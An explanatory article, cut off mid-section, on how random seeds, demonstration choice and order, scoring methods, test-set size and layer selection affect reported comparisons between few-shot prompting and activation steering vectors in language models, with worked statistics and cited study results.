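# Reporting variance across random seeds and task suites when comparing prompting and steering methods for large language models

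## What is compared: few-shot prompts, steering vectors and an average score

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and revises those lists in a stack of layers. It then uses the last layer's list for the last token to compute which token is likely to come next. Few-shot prompting and activation steering can both get a model to do a particular task, such as translating single words, without retraining it. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question and lets the model continue the pattern. Activation steering changes the model's intermediate numbers, called activations, while it runs, so that it behaves roughly as if it had seen the examples.

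Some researchers compare few-shot prompts with steering vectors because they want to save computation. Examples in a prompt use memory and processing time, while a stored vector uses almost none. Others want to know how prompting works inside the model. If one vector reproduces the effect of ten examples, it presumably contains much of the information the model extracted from them. Both groups usually present their evidence as a table of accuracies on simple tasks, often with an average at the end, and readers tend to remember the average.

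### Country to capital, by prompt and by vector

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced the term in-context learning (ICL) for what a model does with solved examples, called demonstrations, in its prompt. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, or weights. In-context learning changes none of these weights, and the demonstrations only condition the next prediction. An N-shot prompt contains N demonstrations. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. They left open whether the model learns a task on the spot or recognizes one it met in training.

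Take the task of naming a country's capital. In the template of Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, a 2-shot prompt looks like this:

```
Example: France → Paris
Example: Japan → Tokyo
Example: Peru →
```

The model scores a point if its next word is "Lima". Without the top two lines, this becomes a zero-shot prompt that leaves the task unclear, since the answer after "Peru" and an arrow could just as well be a language or a continent. Unlike the zero-shot prompts of Brown and colleagues, it contains no instruction. Zero-shot scores on such tasks are therefore very low, so beating them is only weak evidence for a steering method, and few-shot prompting is a stronger baseline.

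Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a way to leave the demonstrations out of the prompt that asks the question. With ten demonstrations, the number Dong and colleagues use, an experimenter first writes a prompt that lists ten countries with their capitals and an eleventh without, so that the text ends in an arrow. The experimenter runs the model on this prompt and records the last arrow's hidden state, which is the list of numbers at that position after some middle layer. This hidden state is the task vector, and it has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B, one of the models Hendel and colleagues tested. The experimenter then runs the model on a new prompt, the single line "Example: Peru →", and replaces the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector. The remaining layers process the altered state as usual, and the next word is the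 answer.

The eleventh country is a dummy query. The model processes it before the arrow, so a vector extracted with Peru in that place might carry information about Lima. Hendel and colleagues therefore extracted the vector with one query and tested it on another. They also tried blocking the model's access to the query during extraction, which worked poorly. They chose the layer by trying the candidates on a development set, a separate batch of questions.

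On the country-to-capital task, LLaMA 13B answered correctly 17% of the time with the bare prompt, 84% with the task vector and 86% with demonstrations. The smaller LLaMA 7B scored 28%, 82% and 80%. Demonstrations therefore scored two points higher than the task vector on the 13B model and two points lower on the 7B model, but these percentages alone are not enough to determine whether a two-point gap is a real difference.

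Hendel and colleagues found better evidence that the vector carries the task. When they projected the LLaMA 13B vector for this task onto the model's vocabulary, the top ten tokens included "capital", "cities", "Paris" and "Madrid". They also inserted vectors for one task into prompts that demonstrated a conflicting task. With demonstrations for "give the last item of the list" and a vector for "give the first item", the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

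Tables usually label a task vector applied to a bare prompt "0-shot", since the final prompt contains no demonstrations. This causes confusion because the method has already used ten demonstrations to extract the vector. A 0-shot task vector that beats a 1-shot prompt has therefore used ten times as many solved examples.

### Other steering vectors

Steering vector is the general term for whatever a researcher adds to or inserts into the activations, and task vectors are only one variety.

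Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced function vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They build each vector from the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. To find the heads that matter most across many tasks, they scramble the answers in a prompt, replace one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers, and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers. The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on that task (ten heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). They add it to the hidden state about a third of the way through the model's layers. Country to capital is one of their six featured tasks. Their main scores count only queries that the model already answers correctly from ten demonstrations, so a function vector that scores 60%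 answers 60% of the queries that prompting gets right.

Liu and colleagues' in-context vectors are computed from pairs of texts. For word tasks, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, paired a question and its right answer (France, Paris) with the same question and a random string of one to five words. The vector is the principal direction of the differences in activations between the two texts in each pair. They added it at every layer and token position, multiplied by a strength that the researcher has to choose.

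Contrastive steering vectors mostly serve another purpose, shifting a model's general behavior. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions and appended either the answer letter that shows a behavior, such as flattering the user, or the letter that shows its opposite. If **a**(p, c) is the activation at one layer for question p with answer letter c, the vector is the mean difference over all questions in the set D:

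$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D} \big[\mathbf{a}(p,c^+) - \mathbf{a}(p,c^-)\big]$$

They multiply v by a positive or negative number and add it at that layer, at every position after the user's prompt. An earlier method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. Averaging over hundreds of pairs makes the vector less noisy. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) calls the difference of means the "standard recipe".

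### The suite of Hendel and colleagues

A task suite is the set of tasks over which a study compares its methods. Hendel and colleagues assembled 18 tasks in four categories:

| Category | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 6 | next letter (a → b), last item of a list, lowercase to uppercase |
| Translation | 4 | French to English, English to Spanish |
| Linguistic | 4 | singular to plural, present to past tense, antonyms |
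| Knowledge | 4 | country to capital, person to native language |

They used only tasks whose answer is a single token, so scoring only required checking whether the next token was correct. They ran seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and averaged over the 18 tasks. The task vector kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting, while the bare prompt reached only 10–20%. A rough average was enough for their purpose, which was to show that a single vector can hold a task, not to determine which method was better.

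Word pairs like these are long out of date as a test of what language models can do, but later suites still build on them. Dong and colleagues expanded the set to 33 tasks and added a fifth category, bijection, in which the model has to map in both directions within one prompt (a → A, but B → b). *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) builds on the tasks of Hendel and colleagues and of Todd and colleagues. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) keeps the four original families and several of the original tasks, including country to capital, and adds three tasks on whole sentences or passages. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) takes its translation and plural tasks from word pairs that Dong and colleagues released. It compares 8-shot prompting with task, function and in-context vectors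 on eight tasks, three of which are reasoning benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions.

### Seeds, spread and averages

Every score in such a table depends on random choices: which ten countries served as demonstrations, in what order, and which countries the researcher then asked about. A random seed is the number that fixes these choices for one run, so that someone else can repeat it. By extension, "five seeds" means five independent runs. Here are three invented runs of one method on two tasks, in percent correct:

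| | Country to capital | Singular to plural | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 80 | 82 | 81 |
| Run 2 | 84 | 70 | 77 |
| Run 3 | 88 | 76 | 82 |
| Mean | 84 | 76 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Standard error | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The standard deviation (SD) describes how far single runs scatter around their mean. For country to capital the deviations are −4, 0 and 4. Square them, add them up (32), divide by one less than the number of runs (16) and take the square root: 4. The standard error (SE) describes how uncertain the mean itself is, in other words how much it would move if someone did all three runs afresh. For n independent runs,

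$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{SD}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which here gives 4/√3, or about 2.3. More runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation about where it was. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, gives a medical example: blood sugar readings from 36 people with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL yield a mean with a standard error of only 5. Habibzadeh also complains that many authors print the standard error because it makes their data look less variable. A "±" in a results table can stand for either, and with five runs the one is more than twice the other.

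The last column shows the task average, which is the mean over all tasks in the suite, with each task counted once. It looks steadier than either task alone because the worst run for capitals (run 1) happened to be the best for plurals. A category average is the mean over the tasks in one category. Each category in the invented table has only one task, so the category averages are 84 for knowledge and 76 for linguistic.

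In the scores Hendel and colleagues published for LLaMA 13B, few-shot prompting averages 87% over all 18 tasks and the task vector averages 79%, a gap of 7.4 points before rounding. Prompting leads by 2 points on linguistic tasks, 7 on algorithmic, 8.5 on knowledge and 12 on translation. The vector is ahead on two individual tasks, next letter and present to past tense. The overall gap therefore depends partly on the mix of tasks as well as on the methods, and it would have been smaller with more verb-form tasks and fewer translation tasks.

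*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes a table typical of later comparisons. It covers nine text classification tasks and gives a ± figure over five seeds for each few-shot and steering score, but none for each method's average. Few-shot prompting averages 76.4%, task vectors 66.2% and in-context vectors 64.4%. Yet on one of the nine tasks, judging whether a sentence is subjective, the task vector scores six points higher than the few-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues had earlier plotted GPT-3's mean score over 42 benchmarks, but warned that the chart "should not be seen as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

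A ranking of prompting and steering based on a table like this could change with a different draw of demonstrations and test questions, or with a different mix of tasks. A standard error over seeds measures only the first kind of variation, because every seed runs the same tasks.

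## What changes between runs of a few-shot prompt

A new seed usually changes the demonstrations, their order and the test questions all at once. If the model samples its answers, the seed also affects what it generates. The researcher normally writes a template, such as "Example:" followed by an arrow, once and uses it for every seed. A template with "Q:" and "A:" might produce a different score, but running more seeds with the original template would not show this.

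Researchers also mean different things by a seed. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) shuffle a pool of solved examples with each seed and take the first n for the prompt. Changing the seed therefore changes which examples appear in their 8-shot prompt, but only the order of the examples in a prompt that contains the whole pool. A spread over seeds would mean something different for these two prompts, even if both were reported in the same table.

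### What greedy decoding removes

A language model can draw its next token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, with a setting called temperature controlling how often unlikely tokens come up. It can also always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding or temperature zero. Greedy decoding removes the noise from sampling, but the demonstrations, their order, the template and the test questions still matter as much as before.

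Sampling noise can be fairly small. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested the model Phi-4 on tree-structured expressions five times at each of several temperatures, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was below 1.5 percentage points at every temperature. Accuracy fell from 36% at temperature zero to 14% at temperature one, so temperature affected accuracy far more than sampling noise did.

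Greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable either. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast inference software, this order depends on how much the software is processing at once, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt was run greedily through Qwen3-8B in a batch of eight identical copies, and the output diverged from the original text at the 58th token. Batches of 32 and 128 reproduced the original text.

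Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how accuracy varied when they ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9 points. For two non-reasoning models of similar size, it was just under 2 points on the same problems and 1 point or less on a larger math test. In 32-bit arithmetic the spread almost disappeared. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so one different token early on can alter much of the text that leads to the answer. The effect should be small on tasks with one-word answers, such as naming a country's capital, because the model writes nothing before the answer.

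Users of commercial models cannot control how the model's arithmetic is carried out. Honda and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 three times on eight reasoning tasks, at temperature zero with the same seed and the same 8-shot prompts. Each task had about 100 test questions. The standard deviation across runs was zero on one task and up to 2.3 points on the others.

### Ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders

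Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, separated the effect of which demonstrations a prompt contains from the effect of their order. For each dataset, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and put each set in ten random orders. They tested all 100 prompts on the same 500 questions, using fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 Nano, a small commercial model.

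Comparing orders across different sets takes some care, because "the third order" means nothing until the examples have a starting position. Li and colleagues therefore sorted each set first: by label and then alphabetically for classification tasks, and just alphabetically for math. An ordering is then a fixed reshuffling of the sorted list. Write $a_{i,j}$ for the accuracy with set i in ordering j, M for the number of sets and P for the number of orderings. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation over orderings within one set, averaged over the sets:

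$$\text{SD}_{\text{order}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{std}(a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,P})$$

Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation over sets within one ordering, averaged over the orderings:

$$\text{SD}_{\text{selection}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \text{std}(a_{1,j},\dots,a_{M,j})$$

If the 100 accuracies are arranged in a grid with one row per set, the first formula works along the rows and the second down the columns. On average across all models and datasets, replacing the whole set of demonstrations moved accuracy by 2.25 points, and shuffling them moved it by 1.97. The small difference is surprising because much more work has gone into choosing good examples than into arranging them.

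The averages cover a wide range. These are some of the models, each averaged over seven datasets, in accuracy points:

| Model | Order SD | Selection SD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Larger models vary less between runs within the Qwen2.5 family, and Li and colleagues see a general trend in that direction, but it is loose. The largest of the three Llama models varies the most. Most of its extra variation comes from DBPedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes and the model's selection SD is 13 points. Gemma-3 27B has a similar outlier on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with an SD of 9 points for selection and 5 for order. Its order SD averages about 1 point on the other six datasets.

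The kind of task matters too:

| Dataset | Kind | Order SD | Selection SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | classification | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| DBPedia | classification | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| MMLU | classification | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | generation (math) | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| MATH | generation (math) | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Example order matters less, relative to example selection, when the model writes out a solution than when it picks a label. Selection SD exceeds order SD by 46% on the two math sets, but by only 9% on the five classification sets. None of these datasets closely resembles a word-pair task such as country to capital, so a researcher with a word-pair suite can expect a spread of roughly 2 points but still has to measure it.

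### How far apart two runs of one method can be

Suppose few-shot prompting has a standard deviation of 2 points on some task, and two researchers each run it once with their own seed. Both scores vary, so their difference varies more than either alone. For independent runs the variances add:

$$\text{SD}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.83$$

A gap of 3 points is 3/2.83, or 1.06, of these standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two runs differ by at least that much 29% of the time and by at least 2 points 48% of the time. Hendel and colleagues reported a 2-point gap between few-shot prompting and the task vector on the country-to-capital task in LLaMA 13B. If each of those scores came from a single run with this much noise, the gap would be no larger than one would expect between two runs of the same method.

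A standard deviation of two points may be too low, because a new seed normally changes both the demonstrations and their order. If one treats the averages of Li and colleagues as the values for a single task, the combined standard deviation is between 2.25 and 3.0. The lower figure assumes that order has no effect common to all sets of demonstrations, and the higher one assumes that the two effects are additive. At 3.0, nearly half of pairs of runs differ by 3 points or more.

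The choice of test questions adds further variation. Li and colleagues used the same 500 questions for all 100 prompts, so their figures don't include this variation. For a method that gets 70% right, a new random sample of 500 questions would typically shift the score by about 2 points, and a sample of 50 by about 6.5. Small suites of word pairs often have test sets closer to 50.

### Order effects in GPT-3 and in newer models

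Early findings showed much larger variation. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labeled film reviews and had it classify further reviews as positive or negative. Reordering the four examples could raise its accuracy from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 93%. They traced much of this variation to the model's tendencies to predict the most frequent label in the prompt and the label that came last. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, it classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative.

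These patterns also appear outside classification. On a test of factual recall with four demonstrations, half of the model's answers repeated one of the demonstrated answers, although one of those was correct for only a quarter of the questions. When the task is to name a country's capital, any such repetition is an error because each country has its own capital.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples in models from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. A good order for one model was not reliably good for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% in a smaller GPT-2. Larger models were less sensitive to order only on some tasks. Accuracy for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had a standard deviation across orders of 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 on judging whether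 a sentence is subjective. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, the task vector beat few-shot prompting by six points on this subjectivity task. The models differ, so the GPT-3 variance proves nothing about that result, but it is a good reason to check the result over more draws of demonstrations.

Swings of 40 points are now mostly in the past, but newer models are still sensitive to order. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) treats order as negligible for text classification because the model's loss (a measure of its error) varied across orders by about 11% of its mean. A steady average can also hide changes on individual questions, since these partly cancel across a test set. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) put the context of each question in eight random orders for Llama-3.2-3B, and the model answered many questions correctly in some orders and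 incorrectly in others.

Longer prompts do not always remove the effect of demonstration order. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 demonstrations, with written-out reasoning when the task called for it, and compared five random orders of the same set. The spread in results across orders stayed low on classification tasks, but they report that it grew with the number of demonstrations on math and detective stories. They conclude that the model learns a procedure from the sequence of demonstrations and is therefore sensitive to their order.

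Their own repetition on a new set of demonstrations supports the growth only in part. These are standard deviations over five ordering seeds, in points:

| Model and task | 16 shots | 32 | 64 | 128 (or 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

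The SD rises steadily only for Qwen2.5-14B, and even that trend is uncertain because the true value of an SD estimated from five runs could be 40% lower or almost three times as high. The difference between models is much clearer. With the same geometry demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B's results vary several times as much as Qwen2.5-14B's, so researchers cannot use one model's error bar for another.

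### How much of the spread comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. A model may give the right answer in words that the scoring program does not recognize, and this happens more often with some templates than with others. A related problem affects scoring methods that only compare the probabilities of the answer options.

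One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each, using greedy decoding. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when it was scored by option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared the answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Model rankings also became more stable. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that all templates rank the models identically.

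Rankings are more stable when the scorer accepts every correct form of the answer, which does not require a judge model. On the MATH benchmark, a rule-based scorer that recognizes equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, even though the demonstrations there changed along with the template.

This is a strong result, and it probably explains away many of the more alarming figures about templates, but some sensitivity remains. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, and only 52% did on a set of graduate-level science questions. The average stayed steady because gains and losses on the other questions offset each other. The study also did not vary the order of demonstrations separately, so it does not challenge the figures in *Order Matters*.

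Judge models also add some noise. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, using two wordings of the same instruction. They repeated each wording to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself, then subtracted that from the effect of rewording. After this correction, rewording still changed verdicts on all four tasks, most of all when the judge had to rate a summary from one to five. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two equivalent instructions led to the same majority verdict on only seven or eight out of ten questions. The judges in both studies had to make their own assessments, whereas the judge used by Hua and colleagues was given the correct answer and only had to check for a match. Replacing that judge with a different model barely changed the results.

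Word-pair suites usually accept one exact token as the answer, so the objection applies to them. In a translation task, a model that writes "large" where the answer key has "big" gets no point. Demonstrations reduce the problem because they show what form the answer should take. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found across 50 open models that few-shot examples make a model less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. But demonstrations do not remove the problem. The Llama model with the 13-point spread on DBPedia averages only 33% there, while the smaller 3-billion-parameter model from the same family averages 78%. Less knowledge of encyclopedia entries seems unlikely to explain the larger model's lower score. More probably, some prompts lead it to answer in a form that the scorer rejects. Reading a few dozen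 of the rejected answers would show whether this is the cause.

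## What changes between runs of a steering method

Like a few-shot prompt, a steering method starts with solved examples drawn from a pool. Before testing, the researcher also extracts a vector from the examples and chooses a layer for it and often a strength to multiply it by. The model then answers the test questions with the vector applied. A new seed may redraw the choices at every step or at only one, so a spread over seeds is hard to interpret without knowing which choices the seed affects.

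### Drawing the examples

The effect of the draw depends on how the method uses the examples. A task vector comes from a single prompt, so it can change with the ten countries in that prompt, their order and the dummy query. A function vector averages over many such prompts. A contrastive vector is a mean over pairs of texts that the model reads separately, so their order has no effect. Each pair counts for less as the number of pairs grows.

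Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how contrastive vectors vary with the number of pairs used to compute them. The study covers 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behavior, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred next week. For each behavior, Braun ran Llama 2 7B Chat on 500 pairs, recorded the activations at layer 13 and averaged the differences into a reference vector. Braun then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 for each size, and measured the cosine similarity between each subset's vector and the reference (1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles). For most behaviors, the similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. With 5 to 30 pairs, the vectors differed widely between draws.

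These similarities are higher than two researchers with separate data would get, because every subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A rough calculation shows how much higher. Let r be the length of a typical single difference divided by the length of the average over all N pairs. If all the differences were identical, r would be 1. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which shortens the average and raises r. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the error in a vector from n random pairs is almost at right angles to the average, so its similarity to the reference is about

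$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (r^2-1)\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)}}$$

Two vectors from separate samples each have their own error, and their similarity is about 1/(1 + (r² − 1)/n). Braun found an r of about 2 for the behaviors that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. With N = 500, this gives:

| Pairs per vector | Subset and reference, r = 2 | Subset and reference, r = 4 | Two separate samples, r = 2 | Two separate samples, r = 4 |
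|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The second and third columns fit what Braun measured at 100 pairs. The last two columns are closer to repeating a study with new examples. A vector from 250 pairs is fairly stable, but two vectors from ten pairs each may differ greatly if the behavior is hard to steer.

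A change in the steering direction does not necessarily change the score, so the score must be measured separately. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train each method on five subsets of the same size and report the standard deviation of the improvement over the unsteered model. Because they fix the training seed, the standard deviation excludes other randomness in training.

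### Extracting from a different prompt

The researcher also decides how to word the extraction prompt and where in it to record the activations. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of prompt on the same 36 behaviors. The prompts combined up to three elements: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five solved examples. They extracted each vector from 250 training questions and tested it on 500 others, always with the same test format.

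Vectors for the same behavior often pointed in quite different directions, with similarities between prompt types ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. One likely reason is where the researchers recorded the activations. At that position, the model is about to produce the answer unless the prompt already includes the answer letter, in which case it is about to produce whatever follows the letter.

Yet the average effects were similar, and no prompt type was consistently best. Braun and colleagues measured how much steering changed the difference between the logit of the intended answer and that of the opposite answer, where logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A behavior that was easy to steer with one kind of prompt was usually easy to steer with the others. Agreement on individual questions was much weaker, and for the vectors from five solved examples it was often negative.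 Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect while helping on different questions.

Cosine similarity is therefore a poor substitute for repeated scores when interpreting an error bar. Stability across draws can also mislead. Braun found that vectors from prompts with an instruction settled fastest, and most reached a similarity above 0.95 with only ten pairs. All the pairs for a behavior shared the same two instructions, one encouraging it and one discouraging it, so part of every difference probably came from the wording of those instructions. New questions would not change that part, so the vector would look stable even if another wording produced a different vector.

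Braun and colleagues did not repeat their comparison of prompt types with new draws, because vectors from 200 or more pairs hardly varied, with similarities above 0.99. Some of that stability comes from overlap between draws. Each behavior had 1,000 questions and 500 were used for testing, so two draws of 250 from the remainder would share half their questions on average. This overlap does not undermine the large differences in direction between prompt types, but establishing a small difference in average effect between two types would require repeated draws.

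### Questions on which steering backfires

Even a fixed vector affects some questions much more than others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues examined 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using Llama 2 7B Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit difference. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer, although the average effect was often positive.

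Some of the variation came from whether the intended answer was labeled A or B, which is unrelated to the behavior. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that each letter was the intended answer equally often, but some vectors still worked much better when it was A and others when it was B. A test set with an uneven mix of letters could therefore make the same vector look better or worse.

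Braun and colleagues found that steering moved about a third of questions in the wrong direction overall, and between 3% and 50% for individual behaviors. None of the seven prompt types solved the problem. When the differences between paired activations in the training data agreed less in direction, steering had a smaller effect and moved more questions the wrong way. Braun and colleagues treat the A-or-B bias as one case of this disagreement. Disagreement is a plausible explanation for these failures, since a single vector cannot match differences that point in many directions, but the evidence is a correlation across 36 behaviors in one model.

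Steering in the wrong direction does not always change the answer, because if the model strongly favors the intended answer, its logit can drop a little and still be the highest. Accuracy therefore need not fall by 33 points when a third of questions move the wrong way. However, such differences between questions make the choice of test questions more important. If the true share is one third, the share in a random sample of 50 questions will usually be between 20% and 47%.

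The wording of the test prompt also matters. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, vectors extracted without these instructions usually still worked, but less well on average. Yang and colleagues applied vectors trained in English to prompts in four other languages. The vectors often still had the intended effect, but the answers tended to become less fluent and less relevant.

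### From one model to another

Brumley and colleagues compared function vectors and in-context vectors in two mid-sized models. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues later tested function vectors and task vectors in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 11 tasks used word pairs like those Hendel and colleagues used: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translations to and from English. They divided each vector's accuracy by the same model's accuracy with five demonstrations (5-shot). The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations in which a vector reached a given share of the 5-shot accuracy.

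| Method | Half of the 5-shot score | Three quarters | 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, searched settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Each figure comes from the best layer for each model and task. Even so, task vectors came within 10% of few-shot prompting in only about a third of cases. The function vectors also had an advantage, because Da Silva and colleagues built them from prompts with ten demonstrations and compared them with prompts that had five.

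Some of the variation follows a pattern. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the models with at least 13 billion parameters. Instruction tuning tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors, so the choice between a base model and its chat version could change which kind of vector looks better. Function vectors often failed at translation from English, which needed more attention heads than the other tasks. Much of the remaining variation is unexplained. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design features, and found none that predicted where the vectors would fail.

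Tan and colleagues had reached the more reassuring conclusion that steerability depends mainly on the dataset, because the behaviors that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too. The findings are compatible, because the same tasks can be easier in both models even if the method works better overall in one of them. Two models are also a small sample. Repeating an experiment with five seeds in one model does not show how well the method works in the other 35.

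### A standard deviation of zero

Some steering scores come with an error bar of zero. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compare ordinary steering, which adds a vector at one fixed strength, with a method called CLAS, which computes a new strength for each token from the model's activations. They report average accuracy over 11 tasks, with standard deviations over four seeds:

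| Model | Fixed strength | CLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.30 ± 0.00 | 56.46 ± 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.10 ± 0.00 | 86.52 ± 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.80 ± 0.00 | 82.68 ± 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.40 ± 0.00 | 88.34 ± 0.26 |

Hsu and colleagues explain the zeros by saying that "Grid search is deterministic". A grid search tries every value on a list, here 20 strengths, and keeps the one with the best score. With the same vector, the same tuning prompts and greedy decoding, it will choose the same strength each time. The seeds must not have changed the data, since new tuning prompts could have changed the result of the search. They affected only the training of CLAS.

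The zeros were probably not measured. For Llama 3.1 70B, the 11 task scores for fixed-strength steering average 74.36. Hsu and colleagues round this to 74.4 in their main results and print 74.40 in the table of seeds, which suggests they copied the rounded number. Four actual runs might have differed slightly, because GPT-5 mini, another language model, graded most of the tasks.

A zero also does not mean that the score is certain. Hsu and colleagues tested each task on 50 prompts, and a fresh set of test prompts would typically move the 70B model's average by up to 1.7 points. New examples for the vector, or new tuning prompts, could move it further. Scores also varied with the extraction method. Fixed-strength steering of the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 46.8, 51.3 or 55.1, depending on which of three methods produced the vector.

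The missing variation doesn't undermine the main result for Qwen, where CLAS leads by 21 points, but it matters on the smallest model, where the lead is only about 5 points. A ± can also cover something other than variation between runs. Elsewhere in the same paper, fixed-strength steering scores 42 ± 31 on grade-school math, where 31 is the standard deviation across the four models.

### Taking the best of many layers

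Layer and strength need special care because researchers usually choose them by comparing scores. If those scores come from the test questions, the chosen setting's score will be too high on average.

Suppose that ten layers work equally well on the country-to-capital task, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each of them on 50 questions. The scores will scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If they were independent, the highest of the ten would on average lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, at about 80%. The researcher would report 80% for a method that gets 70% right. The expected excess grows slowly with the number of settings:

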